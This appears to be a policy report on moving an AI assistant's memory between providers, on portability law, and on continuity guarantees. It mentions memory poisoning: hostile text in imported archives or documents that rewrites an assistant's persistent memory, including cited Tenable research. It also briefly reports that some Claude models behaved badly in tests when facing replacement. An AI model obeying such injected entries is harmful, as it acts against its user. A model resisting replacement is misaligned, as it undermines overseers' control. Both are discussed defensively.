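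Some software tries to combine the two methods. onfabric's *context-use* presents a free tool that reads an entire exported archive on the user's computer and writes memories from it to paste into another assistant. onfabric says these are "much richer" than those ChatGPT writes when prompted. This is plausible, since the tool has more text to work from, but onfabric gives no figures, and the quick setting covers only the last 30 days.

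### The translator's six items after a move

Suppose the translator moves everything from ChatGPT, first by pasting a summary and then, if the new provider allows it, by uploading her archive.

| Item | Pasted summary | Uploaded archive |
|---|---|---|
| Client preferences | Mostly intact, though an exception may lose its client's name | Intact, if the software finds the right chat |
| Glossary of 600 pairs | Not at all, or a handful of pairs | Intact but scattered; pairs kept only in a separate file stay behind |
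| Reasons for past decisions | Mostly not at all | Intact, but hard to find |
| Family circumstances | Altered: the rule about Tuesdays may arrive without the father's stroke | Intact, including medical details she may not want to move |
| Inferred profile | Altered: the old assistant's description of its own description | Not at all; the new assistant infers another |
| "The Basel treatment" | Altered: the name and perhaps the three edits | Intact as examples, without the old model's judgment |

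Neither method is enough by itself. The summary is better for short rules that should apply from the first day, and the archive is better for reasons and examples. The glossary needs its own file, which she could build from the exported chats.

Before she closes the old account, she should open the archive and search it for a few things she knows should be there. A test job will then help her correct her outdated directory.

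### A shared format for conversations

At present, each assistant needs a separate converter to import conversations from each other provider. Five assistants would need 20 converters, four for each. With a shared format, they would need only ten, since each assistant would need one to write the format and one to read it. DTI's AI Conversation Schema is a proposed shared format that specifies how an export should set out messages, their context and metadata such as times. It grew out of work with Inflection, which, VentureBeat reported, planned to let users export their conversations with its chatbot Pi.

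A shared format would save engineers work and make partial imports less likely. However, an assistant could still ignore what it had imported, and a schema for conversations doesn't specify how to describe a saved memory or an inferred profile. Gines (2026), in *Portable AI Memory (PAM)*, proposes a format for memories as well, and compares it to the vCard files used to move contacts between phones. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft supports PAM natively, so its converters rely on observed export files, whose structure the companies may change without notice.

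Data Transfer Initiative's *Open infrastructure* describes how repeatedly syncing contacts between a phone and an email service can create many duplicates of the same friend. Duplicate contacts are only untidy, but duplicate memories could do more harm. If an assistant has two copies of a client's rule and one is out of date, it could put the wrong word in a contract.

### Keeping memory outside the assistant

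A user could avoid most of the moving by storing the memory outside the assistant from the start. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI apps to outside tools and databases. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes using it for a memory hub that the user chooses and several assistants can read and write to. The translator would keep her glossary and client rules there. To change assistants, she would connect the new one to the hub and disconnect the old one.

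The Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* (2025) compares a central memory store to a bank. The alternative is a federated system, in which each assistant keeps its own memory, like cash in separate wallets, but lets other apps query it with the user's permission. Either arrangement would stay current, whereas an export starts to go out of date the day the user downloads it.

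In October 2025, the Social Science Research Council examined five memory servers and found that none could use the conversation history in ChatGPT or Claude. They stored only what the user or the model deliberately saved. Services have since found ways to import that history. MemoryPlugin, for example, accepts exported archives and can sync chats through a browser extension, but such methods may stop working if the provider substantially changes its file formats or web pages.

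The company that runs an outside store can also shut down or lose data, and a single break-in could expose what the user has told every assistant. Moure and colleagues therefore want security built into the standard, as in American open banking. Access also needs limits. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) is developing a Human Context Protocol, which would let users share memory selectively, by role, consent and purpose. A drafting assistant could then see the glossary but not the translator's family circumstances. Each assistant would still determine when to consult the store, and a new model would use the same notes differently.

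### Choosing what to leave behind

Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, helps people limit what they move to a new assistant, whereas most import tools focus on moving more. According to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the tool reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own device. It flags conversations that may be sensitive, using simple rules that look for keywords and patterns related to subjects such as health, money and location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves a clean file for the new service.

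Keyword rules would probably catch the father's stroke but could easily miss an unannounced merger that the translator discussed only as "the Hamburg job". Lena Slachmuijlder, who wrote the article, makes a similar point about places such as Goma and Aleppo, where mentioning someone's ethnicity or a protest may be more dangerous than revealing a bank balance. The tool also requires users to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time, which would be slow for two years of chats. CDT calls it "a demonstration to prompt action from prominent AI companies", and selection would be more useful inside the providers' own import screens.

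### What can go wrong in a transfer

**Other people's data** moves with the user's. The translator's archive contains details of her father's illness and her clients' unpublished contracts, and none of them chose the new provider, whose terms may differ from the old one's. Google says it uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. Importing also leaves the old account intact, so two companies hold the same material until she deletes one copy. A translator who has promised a law firm confidentiality should check both sets of terms before she uploads anything.

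An exported archive is a security risk while it is stored on a laptop or phone. Someone who steals the device may be able to read years of the owner's conversations, and Slachmuijlder warns that in a conflict zone the file could incriminate its owner at a checkpoint. Encrypting the file helps, as does deleting the original from the downloads folder once a protected copy exists.

DTI is alarmed that people give OpenClaw, an AI agent, access to all their local files and their passwords for online services to get more value from their data. This can expose more than sharing an exported archive, which a tool can read without the user's passwords. For direct transfers, DTI wants each company to vet the other's security before any data moves, and it runs a registry for checking recipients.

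Imported data can contain **false or hostile content** even when the recipient has been vetted. An old assistant's mistaken guess can be imported as an established fact. Worse, an archive may include emails and web pages that the user pasted into a chat, and these could contain text written to manipulate an AI system. In the old chat, that text was clearly part of someone else's document. If an import turns it into a memory entry, the new assistant may treat it as the user's standing instruction and follow it in every later conversation. The same could happen with a ready-made memory file from a stranger.

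Providers can reduce this risk by recording where each imported entry came from, separating other people's text from the user's own statements, and leaving new entries inactive until the user approves them. A user can realistically review 50 short entries but not two years of transcripts, so software should treat an imported archive as material to search and never as a source of instructions.

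## Whether users have, and should have, a right to portable memory

Companies chose to build the tools for bringing memory into a new assistant, and they can withdraw them. Users in some places also have legal rights to their data. These rights are strongest for what a user typed and weakest for the profile the assistant inferred about her, which she may never have read and so couldn't recreate.

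### What "provided" means in European law

Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, creates a right to data portability. A person can ask a company for the personal data "which he or she has provided" to it, in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and can pass the data on to another company. She can also have the first company send the data directly to the other if this is technically feasible. The company normally has a month to respond and can't charge. The right applies only if the company's legal basis for processing the data is her consent or a contract with her, so it doesn't cover data processed on other grounds, such as the company's legitimate interests.

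The scope of the right depends on the word "provided". *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), by the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body, reads the word broadly to include both what a person types into a form and what a company observes as she uses the service, such as her search history or the heartbeat recorded by a fitness tracker. The right does not cover what the company works out from those data, such as a credit score or the results of "a personalisation or recommendation process".

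Law firm Bird & Bird's note *The Article 29 Working Party Issues Final Guidelines* lists even the inclusion of observed data among the most controversial parts of the draft. Giovanni Buttarelli, then the European Data Protection Supervisor, called such data "an area of limbo" in testimony to Canadian legislators (openparliament.ca, 2017). The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines at its first meeting.

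On this reading, the translator clearly provided her own messages. It is less clear that she provided the assistant's replies, because the company's software wrote them. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* argued in 2024 that the user arguably helps to create them, and the main providers include them in exports anyway. Saved memories are harder to classify. If she told the assistant to remember that the Hamburg firm wants "must", she provided that entry. If the software extracted it from a passing remark and reworded it, as happened with most of ChatGPT's entries, a company could call it derived data. Her inferred profile is almost exactly the kind of data the Working Party excluded.

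According to the Article 29 Working Party, people can use the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR to see personal data that Article 20 leaves out, including the results of profiling. The company would have to show the translator that it has profiled her as someone who drafts fast and revises late. But it wouldn't have to supply the profile in a format designed for reuse, or send it to a competitor.

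That gap would be serious for most services, but it matters less for an assistant because a language model can read ordinary prose. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* suggests that if AI services can take in data in any format, companies can avoid much of the work of matching their formats. The guidelines also treat data that someone brings to a new company as data she provided there. So the translator could obtain her profile through an access request, paste it into another assistant, and later move the pasted text under Article 20. This works only if she knows to request the profile while her old account still exists.

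A company could also limit what users get from Article 20 without violating it. In *Digging in*, the Data Transfer Initiative worried that a provider might process incoming data by its own methods, keep the result and throw away the original. The guidelines don't require companies to keep data longer just to make it portable, so an assistant that condensed each chat into a profile and then deleted the transcript would leave its user very little to move.

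### Other laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, mainly covers data from connected products such as cars and smart appliances. Its rules on these products apply to virtual assistants only when the assistants interact with the products. Another part of the act helps customers switch between cloud services. A lawyer might argue that an assistant like ChatGPT is a cloud service, but a consumer's claim on that basis would be uncertain.

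The Digital Markets Act (DMA) would be more useful if it applied. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. Under Article 6(9), users of a gatekeeper's designated services can move their data free of charge, with continuous and real-time access, and can authorise other companies to collect it for them. The article covers data that users provide or generate through their activity. Moure and colleagues read the act as including provisions for inferred data, but it remains open whether a profile written from someone's chats counts as "generated through" their activity.

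Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* explains that the DMA's list of platform services includes virtual assistants but not AI itself. The act can also apply when a gatekeeper builds AI into a service that the EU has already designated, such as a search engine. In a consultation described in the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), some respondents asked for a new category covering chatbots. Some wanted gatekeepers to be required to transfer chat histories and even model parameters. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers, said that the AI sector is highly competitive and that intervention would be premature.

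By April 2026 no company had notified the Commission of a virtual assistant large enough to meet the thresholds, and the Commission was still considering whether to designate some AI services. In June, Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* that large technology companies were giving EU enforcers user numbers for their assistants. No designation appears to have followed by early December.

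The Commission did classify ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That act deals with matters such as risk assessments and audits, and it gives users no right to move their memory. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect far-reaching consequences for AI companies' products.

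As of December 2026, no U.S. state or federal law, and no prominent bill, appears to create a specific right to move an assistant's memory. California comes closest. Its privacy law treats inferences about a person as personal information that a company must disclose on request, as Moure and colleagues note. Utah's Digital Choice Act includes substantial portability duties, but they apply to social media services. The Data Transfer Initiative reports similar proposals in several other states. It expects lawmakers' interests in portability and AI to converge, since state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025.

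| Law | Does it cover a consumer assistant? | What can a user do with the inferred profile? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 20 | Yes, if the provider relies on consent or a contract | Nothing, on the official reading |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | See it, but not necessarily in a reusable format |
| EU Data Act | Only in limited cases | Probably nothing |
| Digital Markets Act | Only after designation, or as part of a designated service | Unsettled |
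| California privacy law | Yes, if the company is large enough | Ask to see the inferences |
| Utah's Digital Choice Act | No | Nothing |

### The argument for a stronger right

Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued for new state laws in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025). The more an assistant learns about someone, they wrote, the more inertia that person will feel, whatever the product's quality or privacy. The case for requiring companies to make memory portable has four premises:

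1. Memory makes it costly to leave an assistant.
2. Users can't foresee that cost when they start.
3. Competition does not reliably correct the problem.
4. Portability lowers the cost at a tolerable risk.

In a hypothetical case, a rival assistant would save the translator an hour a week, but she would need 60 hours to rebuild her glossary, client rules and working habits. It would take her more than a year to recover that time. If an export cut the rebuilding to 15 hours, she would break even in 15 weeks. Without the export, a rival could become much better than her current assistant before she had a reason to switch.

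Nobody seems to have measured how much this deters real users from switching, and memory may be only part of what keeps them. In *Digging in*, the Data Transfer Initiative judged that differences between models probably shape a user's experience far more than customisation does. The protests over GPT-4o also suggest that people can find a change of model painful even when their stored memory survives. In March 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative observed users switching assistants over companies' values, sometimes in sudden reaction to news, while providers and internet commenters explained how to bring their data along. Those who left may have had little stored, or may have cared enough to accept the loss. Researchers could learn more by randomly turning memory on or off for new users and comparing how many leave within a year.

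The evidence that users can't foresee what they would lose is indirect but fairly good. The interviews described earlier showed that many users don't know what their assistant has stored, so they can't estimate how much losing it would affect them. The potential loss also grows with use, as with the translator, who had no glossary to lose on her first day. The GDPR already requires companies to tell people about portability when they collect data, but a line in a privacy notice is unlikely to change how someone uses a chatbot two years later. The Article 29 Working Party also recommended a reminder before anyone closes an account, which would prevent some losses but come too late to affect the choice of assistant.

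### What the voluntary tools show

Claude and Gemini now accept memory from competitors, which counts against any claim that users are trapped. Chris Riley, who leads the Data Transfer Initiative, described the market as "fairly open" in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (2025). He argued that good voluntary tools could make further burdensome regulation unnecessary.

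But the voluntary import tools depend partly on companies letting users download their data, a practice that regulation encouraged. Gemini's import tool can read a ChatGPT archive because OpenAI lets users download one, and the Data Transfer Initiative credits the GDPR with helping to create the expectation that people can download their data.

A challenger gains from making it easy for a competitor's users to switch to its product, while the market leader has more to lose from easy switching. ChatGPT has the weakest import option of the three. A challenger that became the leader might also become less willing to make switching easy.

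Moure and colleagues give examples of companies restricting access when a rival became a threat. Anthropic temporarily cut off the coding app Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Slack's owner limited outside access to workplace data while launching a competing product. When they wrote in August 2025, OpenAI did not let other developers retrieve a user's ChatGPT memories through a software interface, even with the user's consent. These cases show that companies have an incentive to restrict access, but none involved a company withdrawing a tool for exporting memory.

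A year later, the Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete", and noted that a post in favour of portable memory on OpenAI's developer forum had attracted little interest. Most users never visit a developer forum, and they may not want an export until they need one, so this doesn't necessarily mean that few people want portable memory. Existing tools are good evidence that companies can offer portability at a bearable cost, but weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

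### Why people have seldom used earlier rights

Few Europeans have used the data portability tools available under the DMA, which suggests portability may be less valuable than its supporters say. The European Commission reports that "thousands" of people have used the tools to download their data, and that around 40 outside companies have connected to the gatekeepers' systems. The Commission calls this impact tangible, but it is tiny for platforms used by hundreds of millions of people.

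People used some of the act's other rights much more. When gatekeepers had to ask before combining data from different services, over 45% of users refused in some cases, and up to 90% in others. After Apple had to offer a choice of browsers, Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. In both cases, a screen showed people the choice and they could make it with one tap. To move their data, people have to find the tool, wait for a file and have somewhere useful to send it. A right to portable memory would probably go unused too if companies put the option at the bottom of a settings page.

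Until recently, few services could do much with an archive from another service. An AI assistant can, and the translator has an obvious use for her archive. But a few thousand users are too few to pressure a company by threatening to leave. Low use therefore weakens the claim that portability improves competition more than it weakens the case for letting an individual recover two years of work.

### Who has a claim to an inference

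A provider can object that it did the work of composing the profile, and that it would have less reason to infer things well if competitors could take the result for free. A detailed profile might also reveal how the provider's system works. In 2024 the Data Transfer Initiative's own principles excluded "inferred data" that a company uses to improve its service.

These objections are stronger for some data than for others. The Article 29 Working Party illustrated its exclusion with credit scores and anti-money-laundering profiles, which companies create to protect themselves or meet legal duties. The translator's profile, by contrast, exists to improve her drafts. An entry such as "Wants doubtful passages listed first" reveals almost nothing about how the software inferred it, and the software could not have inferred it without her two years of corrections. A confidence score or a numerical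 representation of her habits might reveal more about the system and be of little use to another model.

It would make sense to let users move any readable statement about them that the system uses to shape its answers, while the provider keeps its methods and model. This would leave most of the incentive intact, since a company that is better at inferring would keep that advantage after a user took these statements elsewhere. The guidelines take a similar approach to trade secrets in the data that Article 20 already covers. A company can leave the secrets out, but it can't use them or a general business risk to justify refusing the whole request.

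Some of those statements will be wrong, and a company that exports data under Article 20 has no specific duty to check their quality first. Users therefore need to be able to correct a profile before they send it.

### The people mentioned in the chats

The translator's father never agreed to let a second company know about his stroke, but the law doesn't treat this as a reason to refuse her a copy of her records. The Article 29 Working Party compares such records to a phone bill, which also lists the people a subscriber called, and says the subscriber should still get a copy. The restrictions apply to the company that receives the data, which may not use other people's information for its own purposes, such as marketing or building profiles of them. It must keep the data under the user's sole control and use it only for personal or household needs.

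That fits a contact list better than an assistant. Google's use of imported chats for training is hard to reconcile with keeping a father's medical history under his daughter's sole control. The guidelines' reassurance also doesn't cover the translator's client files, because they aren't personal or household material. A portability law for assistants should at least forbid recipients from training on imported data about other people without a separate legal basis. The Working Party also recommended tools that let people leave out data about others, which would fit well on the import screens.

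Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to block transfers. The European Commission expects forthcoming guidance on the DMA and the GDPR to stop gatekeepers from using "fallacious privacy and security arguments" to avoid their duties. Skrmetti and Frazier accept that a company may have good reason to block a transfer to an untrustworthy recipient, but want regulators to examine such barriers closely. Most of the privacy risk comes from sending data to other companies. If the translator downloads a copy to her own encrypted disk, she doesn't disclose her father's information to anyone new.

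### Two sets of proposals

The Data Transfer Initiative's five principles for AI services include the scope and security vetting described earlier. Under these principles, users should also be able to download their personal data or have a service transfer it directly. Services should follow an open technical specification and exchange data reciprocally, so that any service that imports data also exports it. They should communicate through open protocols without unduly restrictive terms.

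The argument for portability is that people who can leave will choose services that meet their needs, which gives companies a reason to compete on quality. The Data Transfer Initiative now includes data used for customisation in its scope. This reverses its earlier exclusion of inferences, at least for a profile like the translator's. The organisation does not advocate specific bills.

Moure and colleagues, at the Social Science Research Council, want regulators to do more. They argue that as AI models become interchangeable, companies will compete on what they know about each user. In their view, a company that knows its users better will be used more and so learn more about them, and newcomers won't be able to catch up. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* similarly predicts that lasting advantage will come from "sustained understanding of individuals over time".

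The proposal would require the DMA's gatekeepers and all major AI providers that control user memory to open that memory, free of charge, to accredited developers whom the user has authorised. It covers data the user provided, data the service observed, and inferences that materially shape the user's experience, and it explicitly includes AI memory. It also calls for regulators to confirm that existing portability rights cover AI memory. If companies still withheld it, competition authorities could treat forcing customers to use a provider's own memory store as illegal tying, which means making people take one product to get another. The proposal would also keep intimate conversations away from advertisers, let users correct and delete what an assistant has learned, and turn long-term memory off by default for sensitive subjects.

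Moure and colleagues cite open banking as a precedent. EU law requires banks to give licensed companies access to account data when a customer agrees. In the United States, a voluntary standard now supports 114 million customer connections. This shows that companies can share sensitive data on a large scale, although JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complains that the intermediaries create security risks. But bank records are much more uniform than an assistant's memory. A €40 payment means the same thing at any bank, while a phrase like "the Basel treatment" means little without examples. Moure and colleagues also concede that open standards don't guarantee competition, since Google came to dominate email and browsers even though email and the web run on open standards.

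### How far the right should go

The evidence best supports a right to download, in a documented format, everything readable that an assistant has stored about the user, including the inferred profile. In the EU this would add little to the cost of answering access requests, because companies already have to disclose the profile to any user who asks. The case for this right also doesn't depend on proving lock-in. Even if the translator never wanted to change providers, a copy would help her if a software fault erased the assistant's memory of her or an update rewrote her profile.

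Continuous access for outside developers is harder to justify for now. It would keep a copy up to date and make switching easier, but each connection adds another place where her clients' contracts could leak. Regulators could start with the largest providers and vetted recipients, and see whether people use it. A duty to accept imports is the hardest to justify. Under the GDPR, companies can refuse incoming data, and a small provider might struggle to screen an archive for hostile instructions. Such a provider could still tell users what it accepts before they close their old accounts.

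Lawmakers should define the right by how the data are used. The Data Transfer Initiative points out that AI agents, which carry out tasks with outside tools, may keep personal data in files, settings and permissions as well as in anything labelled memory. The law firm Hogan Lovells finds that existing EU digital rules only partly address the competition problems agents raise. If the translator's provider moved her client rules from the memory page to an agent's working files, a right to export "memory" might no longer cover them, even though the agent used them in every contract it drafted.

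## Which continuity guarantees providers could give

Exports leave users to prepare for a loss themselves. A continuity guarantee would shift part of that burden to the provider. It is a binding promise about notice, access, recovery or transfer when an assistant's memory, or the service around it, changes. AI companies already make such commitments, but they give software developers more precise ones than people who only chat with an assistant.

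### Four things that can stay the same

Continuity can mean that any of these stays as it was:

1. **The data.** The translator's note on "the Basel treatment" is still in storage, word for word.
2. **Access.** She can open the note, and the assistant can retrieve it.
3. **Its meaning to the system.** The software still treats the note as an instruction to follow, and not as something she once happened to mention.
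4. **The model's behaviour.** When the note calls for shorter sentences, the assistant shortens them about as much as before.

Each of these can fail while the ones above it hold. A temporary outage blocks access to data that still exist. If a new provider imports the note as part of a searchable archive, she has the data and can find them, but the rule no longer applies automatically. Retiring a model may change only the behaviour.

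| Guarantee | Forgetting it guards against | What it keeps the same |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Closure, model retirement, planned deletion | Nothing by itself, but it gives users time to save the data |
| Read-only period after closure | Closure | The data and the user's access |
| Version history with a restore option | Silent rewriting, deletion, loss of detail | The data |
| Ban on silent rewriting | Silent rewriting | The data and their meaning |
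| Overlap between old and new models | Model retirement | Behaviour, for a while |
| Transfer to a successor | Closure when a company fails | The data and access, and their meaning if the successor's software can use them |
| Preservation of retired models | Model retirement | Behaviour, if users can still run the model |

None of these guarantees would fix failed retrieval. A provider could promise a minimum score on memory tests, but that would be a guarantee of quality rather than continuity.

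### How much notice providers give

Developers who build on other companies' models can look up how long they have before a model disappears, in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Individuals outside Europe have to rely on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the closure of a whole service. (Separate terms apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.)

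| What is ending | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| A publicly released Claude model, for developers | 60 days |
| A generally available OpenAI model, for developers | 6 months |
| A specialised version of such a model | 3 months |
| An OpenAI preview model | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| ChatGPT or another OpenAI service for individuals | "Advance notice", with no length given |

The same terms require OpenAI to give subscribers at least 30 days' notice of a price rise, but don't specify how much notice it must give before closing the service.

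Anyone can check whether Anthropic keeps its promise of at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, because the company publishes the date of each announcement and each retirement. All 11 announcements since September 2024 met that minimum, but notice periods have shrunk. Developers using Claude Opus 3 had 189 days to move, while the five announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice but gave developers three months' notice for the version called chatgpt-4o-latest. It also let developers use the original May 2024 version until October 23.

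Two weeks is short even for saving the data. The export can take a week or more to arrive, and the user then has to find out what is missing. The translator might need several more weeks to put her glossary in order, and she might be ill or on a deadline when the email comes. Sixty days' notice seems a reasonable minimum before a provider closes a service or redesigns its memory. The main expense is running the old service for longer.

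OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* for May 28, 2026 that it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of removing older models "with limited usage". Low use is a poor reason to give people less time to switch. It means fewer people are affected, but those who still choose an old model after newer ones appear may find it hardest to leave.

### A read-only period after closure

A provider that closes a service could let users view and download their memory for a while after they can no longer add to it. OpenAI planned to close Evals, a platform developers used to test models, in this way. It announced the closure on June 3, 2026, and planned to make existing tests read-only on October 31 and shut the platform down on November 30. This gave customers a month to collect anything they had overlooked, and OpenAI also provided a guide to moving their work to another tool. For an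 older product, the Assistants API, OpenAI gave a year's notice and pointed developers to two replacements.

These closures show that a large provider can close a service in stages, though the company's notices give no figures for how many customers moved in time. They are weaker evidence that ordinary users would cope, because the customers were programmers whose job includes moving software, and they had longer than the few days Soulmate's users got.

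To offer a month of read-only access, an assistant provider would need storage, security and some customer support, but wouldn't have to run a language model. An inspector could check compliance by closing a test account and trying to download its contents.

The read-only period should also cover people who lose access while the service stays open. OpenAI can delete the account of a user who breaks its rules, and can close a free account that has been inactive for over a year. If someone opened an account with a work email address, OpenAI may transfer it to the employer, whose administrator can then remove the user's access. A suspended user can appeal, but OpenAI's terms don't entitle her to a copy of her data in the meantime. Letting her download that data, such as two years of client notes, would not let her resume whatever led to the suspension. The provider could withhold illegal material.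 Anyone who wants their memory deleted immediately should be able to skip the read-only period.

### Seeing and undoing changes

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on AI agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback. None of the works from before 2025 dealt with rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after memory was corrupted, or what resources it required.

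The survey found that rollback and the origin of derived memories are less visible to users than basic controls. This finding is based on the public documentation of several products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so it doesn't show what the companies can do internally.

Anthropic already sells developers much of what such a guarantee would need. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a permanent version, so developers can recover earlier states of the memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. The tools in Anthropic's *Memory Versions* identify who made a change and let developers redact old versions, which would otherwise preserve details that someone wanted removed.

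With similar tools, the translator could see that her profile changed on May 3 after a chat about a museum catalogue, and change it back. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists version history only for saved memories, not for the summary in its newer memory system.

A history is of little use if it disappears with the memory. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* quotes a Reddit user whose saved-memory panel went blank "with no history at all". Several others reported the same problem. These are users' accounts of what they saw on screen, so the data may have survived elsewhere. Still, a provider that offers restoration should keep the history separate from the live memory and regularly practise recovering it.

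Version history would also help after an attack. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) describes research by the security company Tenable, which found that hostile text in a document or web page could instruct ChatGPT to change its persistent memory. A user who can see when an entry appeared and where it came from is more likely to recognise that she never wrote it.

*Always-On Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier state might repeat a payment or regain a permission that the user had since withdrawn. The survey also distinguishes undoing a change to stored information from undoing an effect in the outside world. If the translator restores "chief executive" to her client rules, the contract sent yesterday will still contain "managing director". A provider can promise to restore the record, but it should leave current permissions unchanged and show the user which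 recent answers used the faulty entry.

A ban on all silent rewriting of memories would go too far. Background updates like OpenAI's keep memory from becoming outdated, and few people want to approve an edit every time a planned trip becomes a past one. Someone who gets 30 approval requests a week will soon approve them without reading them.

A narrower rule could let the software update dates and finished plans by itself, provided that it recorded the change. The software would have to tell the user before altering a preference or instruction she had stated, and it would need her consent to change entries she had locked. Software will sometimes misclassify a change, so it should keep the old wording of every entry it changes.

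Auditors could check compliance by planting known facts in test accounts, using the accounts for several months, and comparing the assistant's answers with its log of memory changes. They would need to test the answers because a log that covered only ChatGPT's incomplete memory summary could be accurate and still omit a change that affected them.

### Keeping old models available

During an overlap, the translator could give last year's contract to both the old and new models and compare the terms each marks as doubtful. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers got extra time of this sort. They kept GPT-4o in custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, for seven weeks after other users lost it. Existing conversations moved to newer models by default.

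A provider can also change a model without retiring it. On May 28, 2026, the day it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers easier to read and less dependent on bullet points. Many users would welcome that, but someone who had written detailed instructions to get the same result might find that those instructions now overcorrected. A promise that applied only to retirements would not cover such updates. Developers can often choose a dated version of a model, and ChatGPT could offer the previous version for a few weeks after a major update.

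The most ambitious promise so far is to preserve the models themselves. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The promise also covers future models with significant internal use. Anthropic gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers may want to study them, models might have interests that matter morally, and some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.

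Users can't do anything with stored weights until the company runs the model again. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the commitment but wanted practical ways to keep some access to earlier models. Anthropic has since kept one retired model available. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to all paying subscribers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It made no promise to do the same for other models.

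The main obstacle to keeping old models available is cost, which Anthropic says rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* asked how OpenAI can then offer about 100 models to developers. OpenAI also retires old models by the dozen, but it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. This suggests that old models can stay available if customers pay enough. Subscribers might be able to split the expense of running one if there were 10,000 of them, but probably not if there were only 50.

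Outsiders can't easily verify that a company still has a model's weights. Another comment on LessWrong suggested restarting old models from time to time, for the models' own sake. An annual restart would also help verify that the weights still exist, if the company ran the model on a fixed set of prompts and an auditor compared the answers with those recorded at retirement.

### When the company itself fails

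Anthropic's preservation promise lasts only as long as the company does, so it wouldn't help users in a bankruptcy. OpenAI may transfer its contract with users to a successor, but its terms don't require the successor to keep a user's memory working. OpenAI also doesn't warrant that content will not be "lost or altered". Where the law allows, it excludes indirect damages for lost data and limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. At $20 a month, the translator could recover at most $240, even if she needed several weeks to rebuild her glossary.

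An assistant's memory is harder to move than a telephone number, so number portability is an imperfect model for memory continuity. Customers in many countries can keep their number when they change company because it is a short string that every network uses in the same way, and the old company normally still exists to release it. A company that takes over a memory may have software that can store the profile but not apply it, or may want the profile for advertising.

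A provider could pay an independent custodian to hold encrypted copies of users' memories and release them to users if the company fails. The custodian would charge a fee and become another target for thieves. Trial recoveries would show whether the copies could be restored. Users should be able to refuse the transfer of their memories to any new owner and just take a copy.

Automatic exports to storage that the user controls would be cheaper. If the translator's assistant sent an encrypted copy of its memory to her own disk every Sunday, she would lose at most a week of changes in a sudden provider bankruptcy, though she would still need another assistant that could use the copy.

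### Small companies, unsafe models and dependence

A company with five employees may be unable to run two models side by side or pay a custodian. It may not control when its assistant changes if it rents the model from a larger firm. OpenAI, for instance, warns developers against relying on preview models for critical work unless they can switch at short notice. Requiring every guarantee from every provider by law could drive small ones out and leave users with less choice. Almost any provider can afford to give notice and a usable export, and automatic exports can replace a read-only period if the company runs out of money. Running old and new models side by side and keeping old ones available long term are better suited to the largest providers, if any provider should have to offer them.

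Safety is a stronger reason to limit some of the guarantees. A provider that discovers a model giving dangerous advice can't wait 60 days to retire it, and OpenAI allows for faster retirement when safety or legal compliance requires it. The exception should apply only to the model, and users should keep access to their memory. The translator's glossary is harmless even if the model gives dangerous advice. If the memory might contain hostile instructions, the provider can supply it as plain text that no assistant acts on. The provider should also have to give a regulator its reasons for using the exception, because it could otherwise cite safety when it is only cutting costs.

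The more troubling objection is that guarantees could deepen dependence. The experiments on saved files suggest that a credible promise gives users a reason to remember less. People who use AI companions may also depend on them emotionally. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, lists emotional dependence among the documented risks. It also lists weak ways of ending a conversation among the design features associated with harm.

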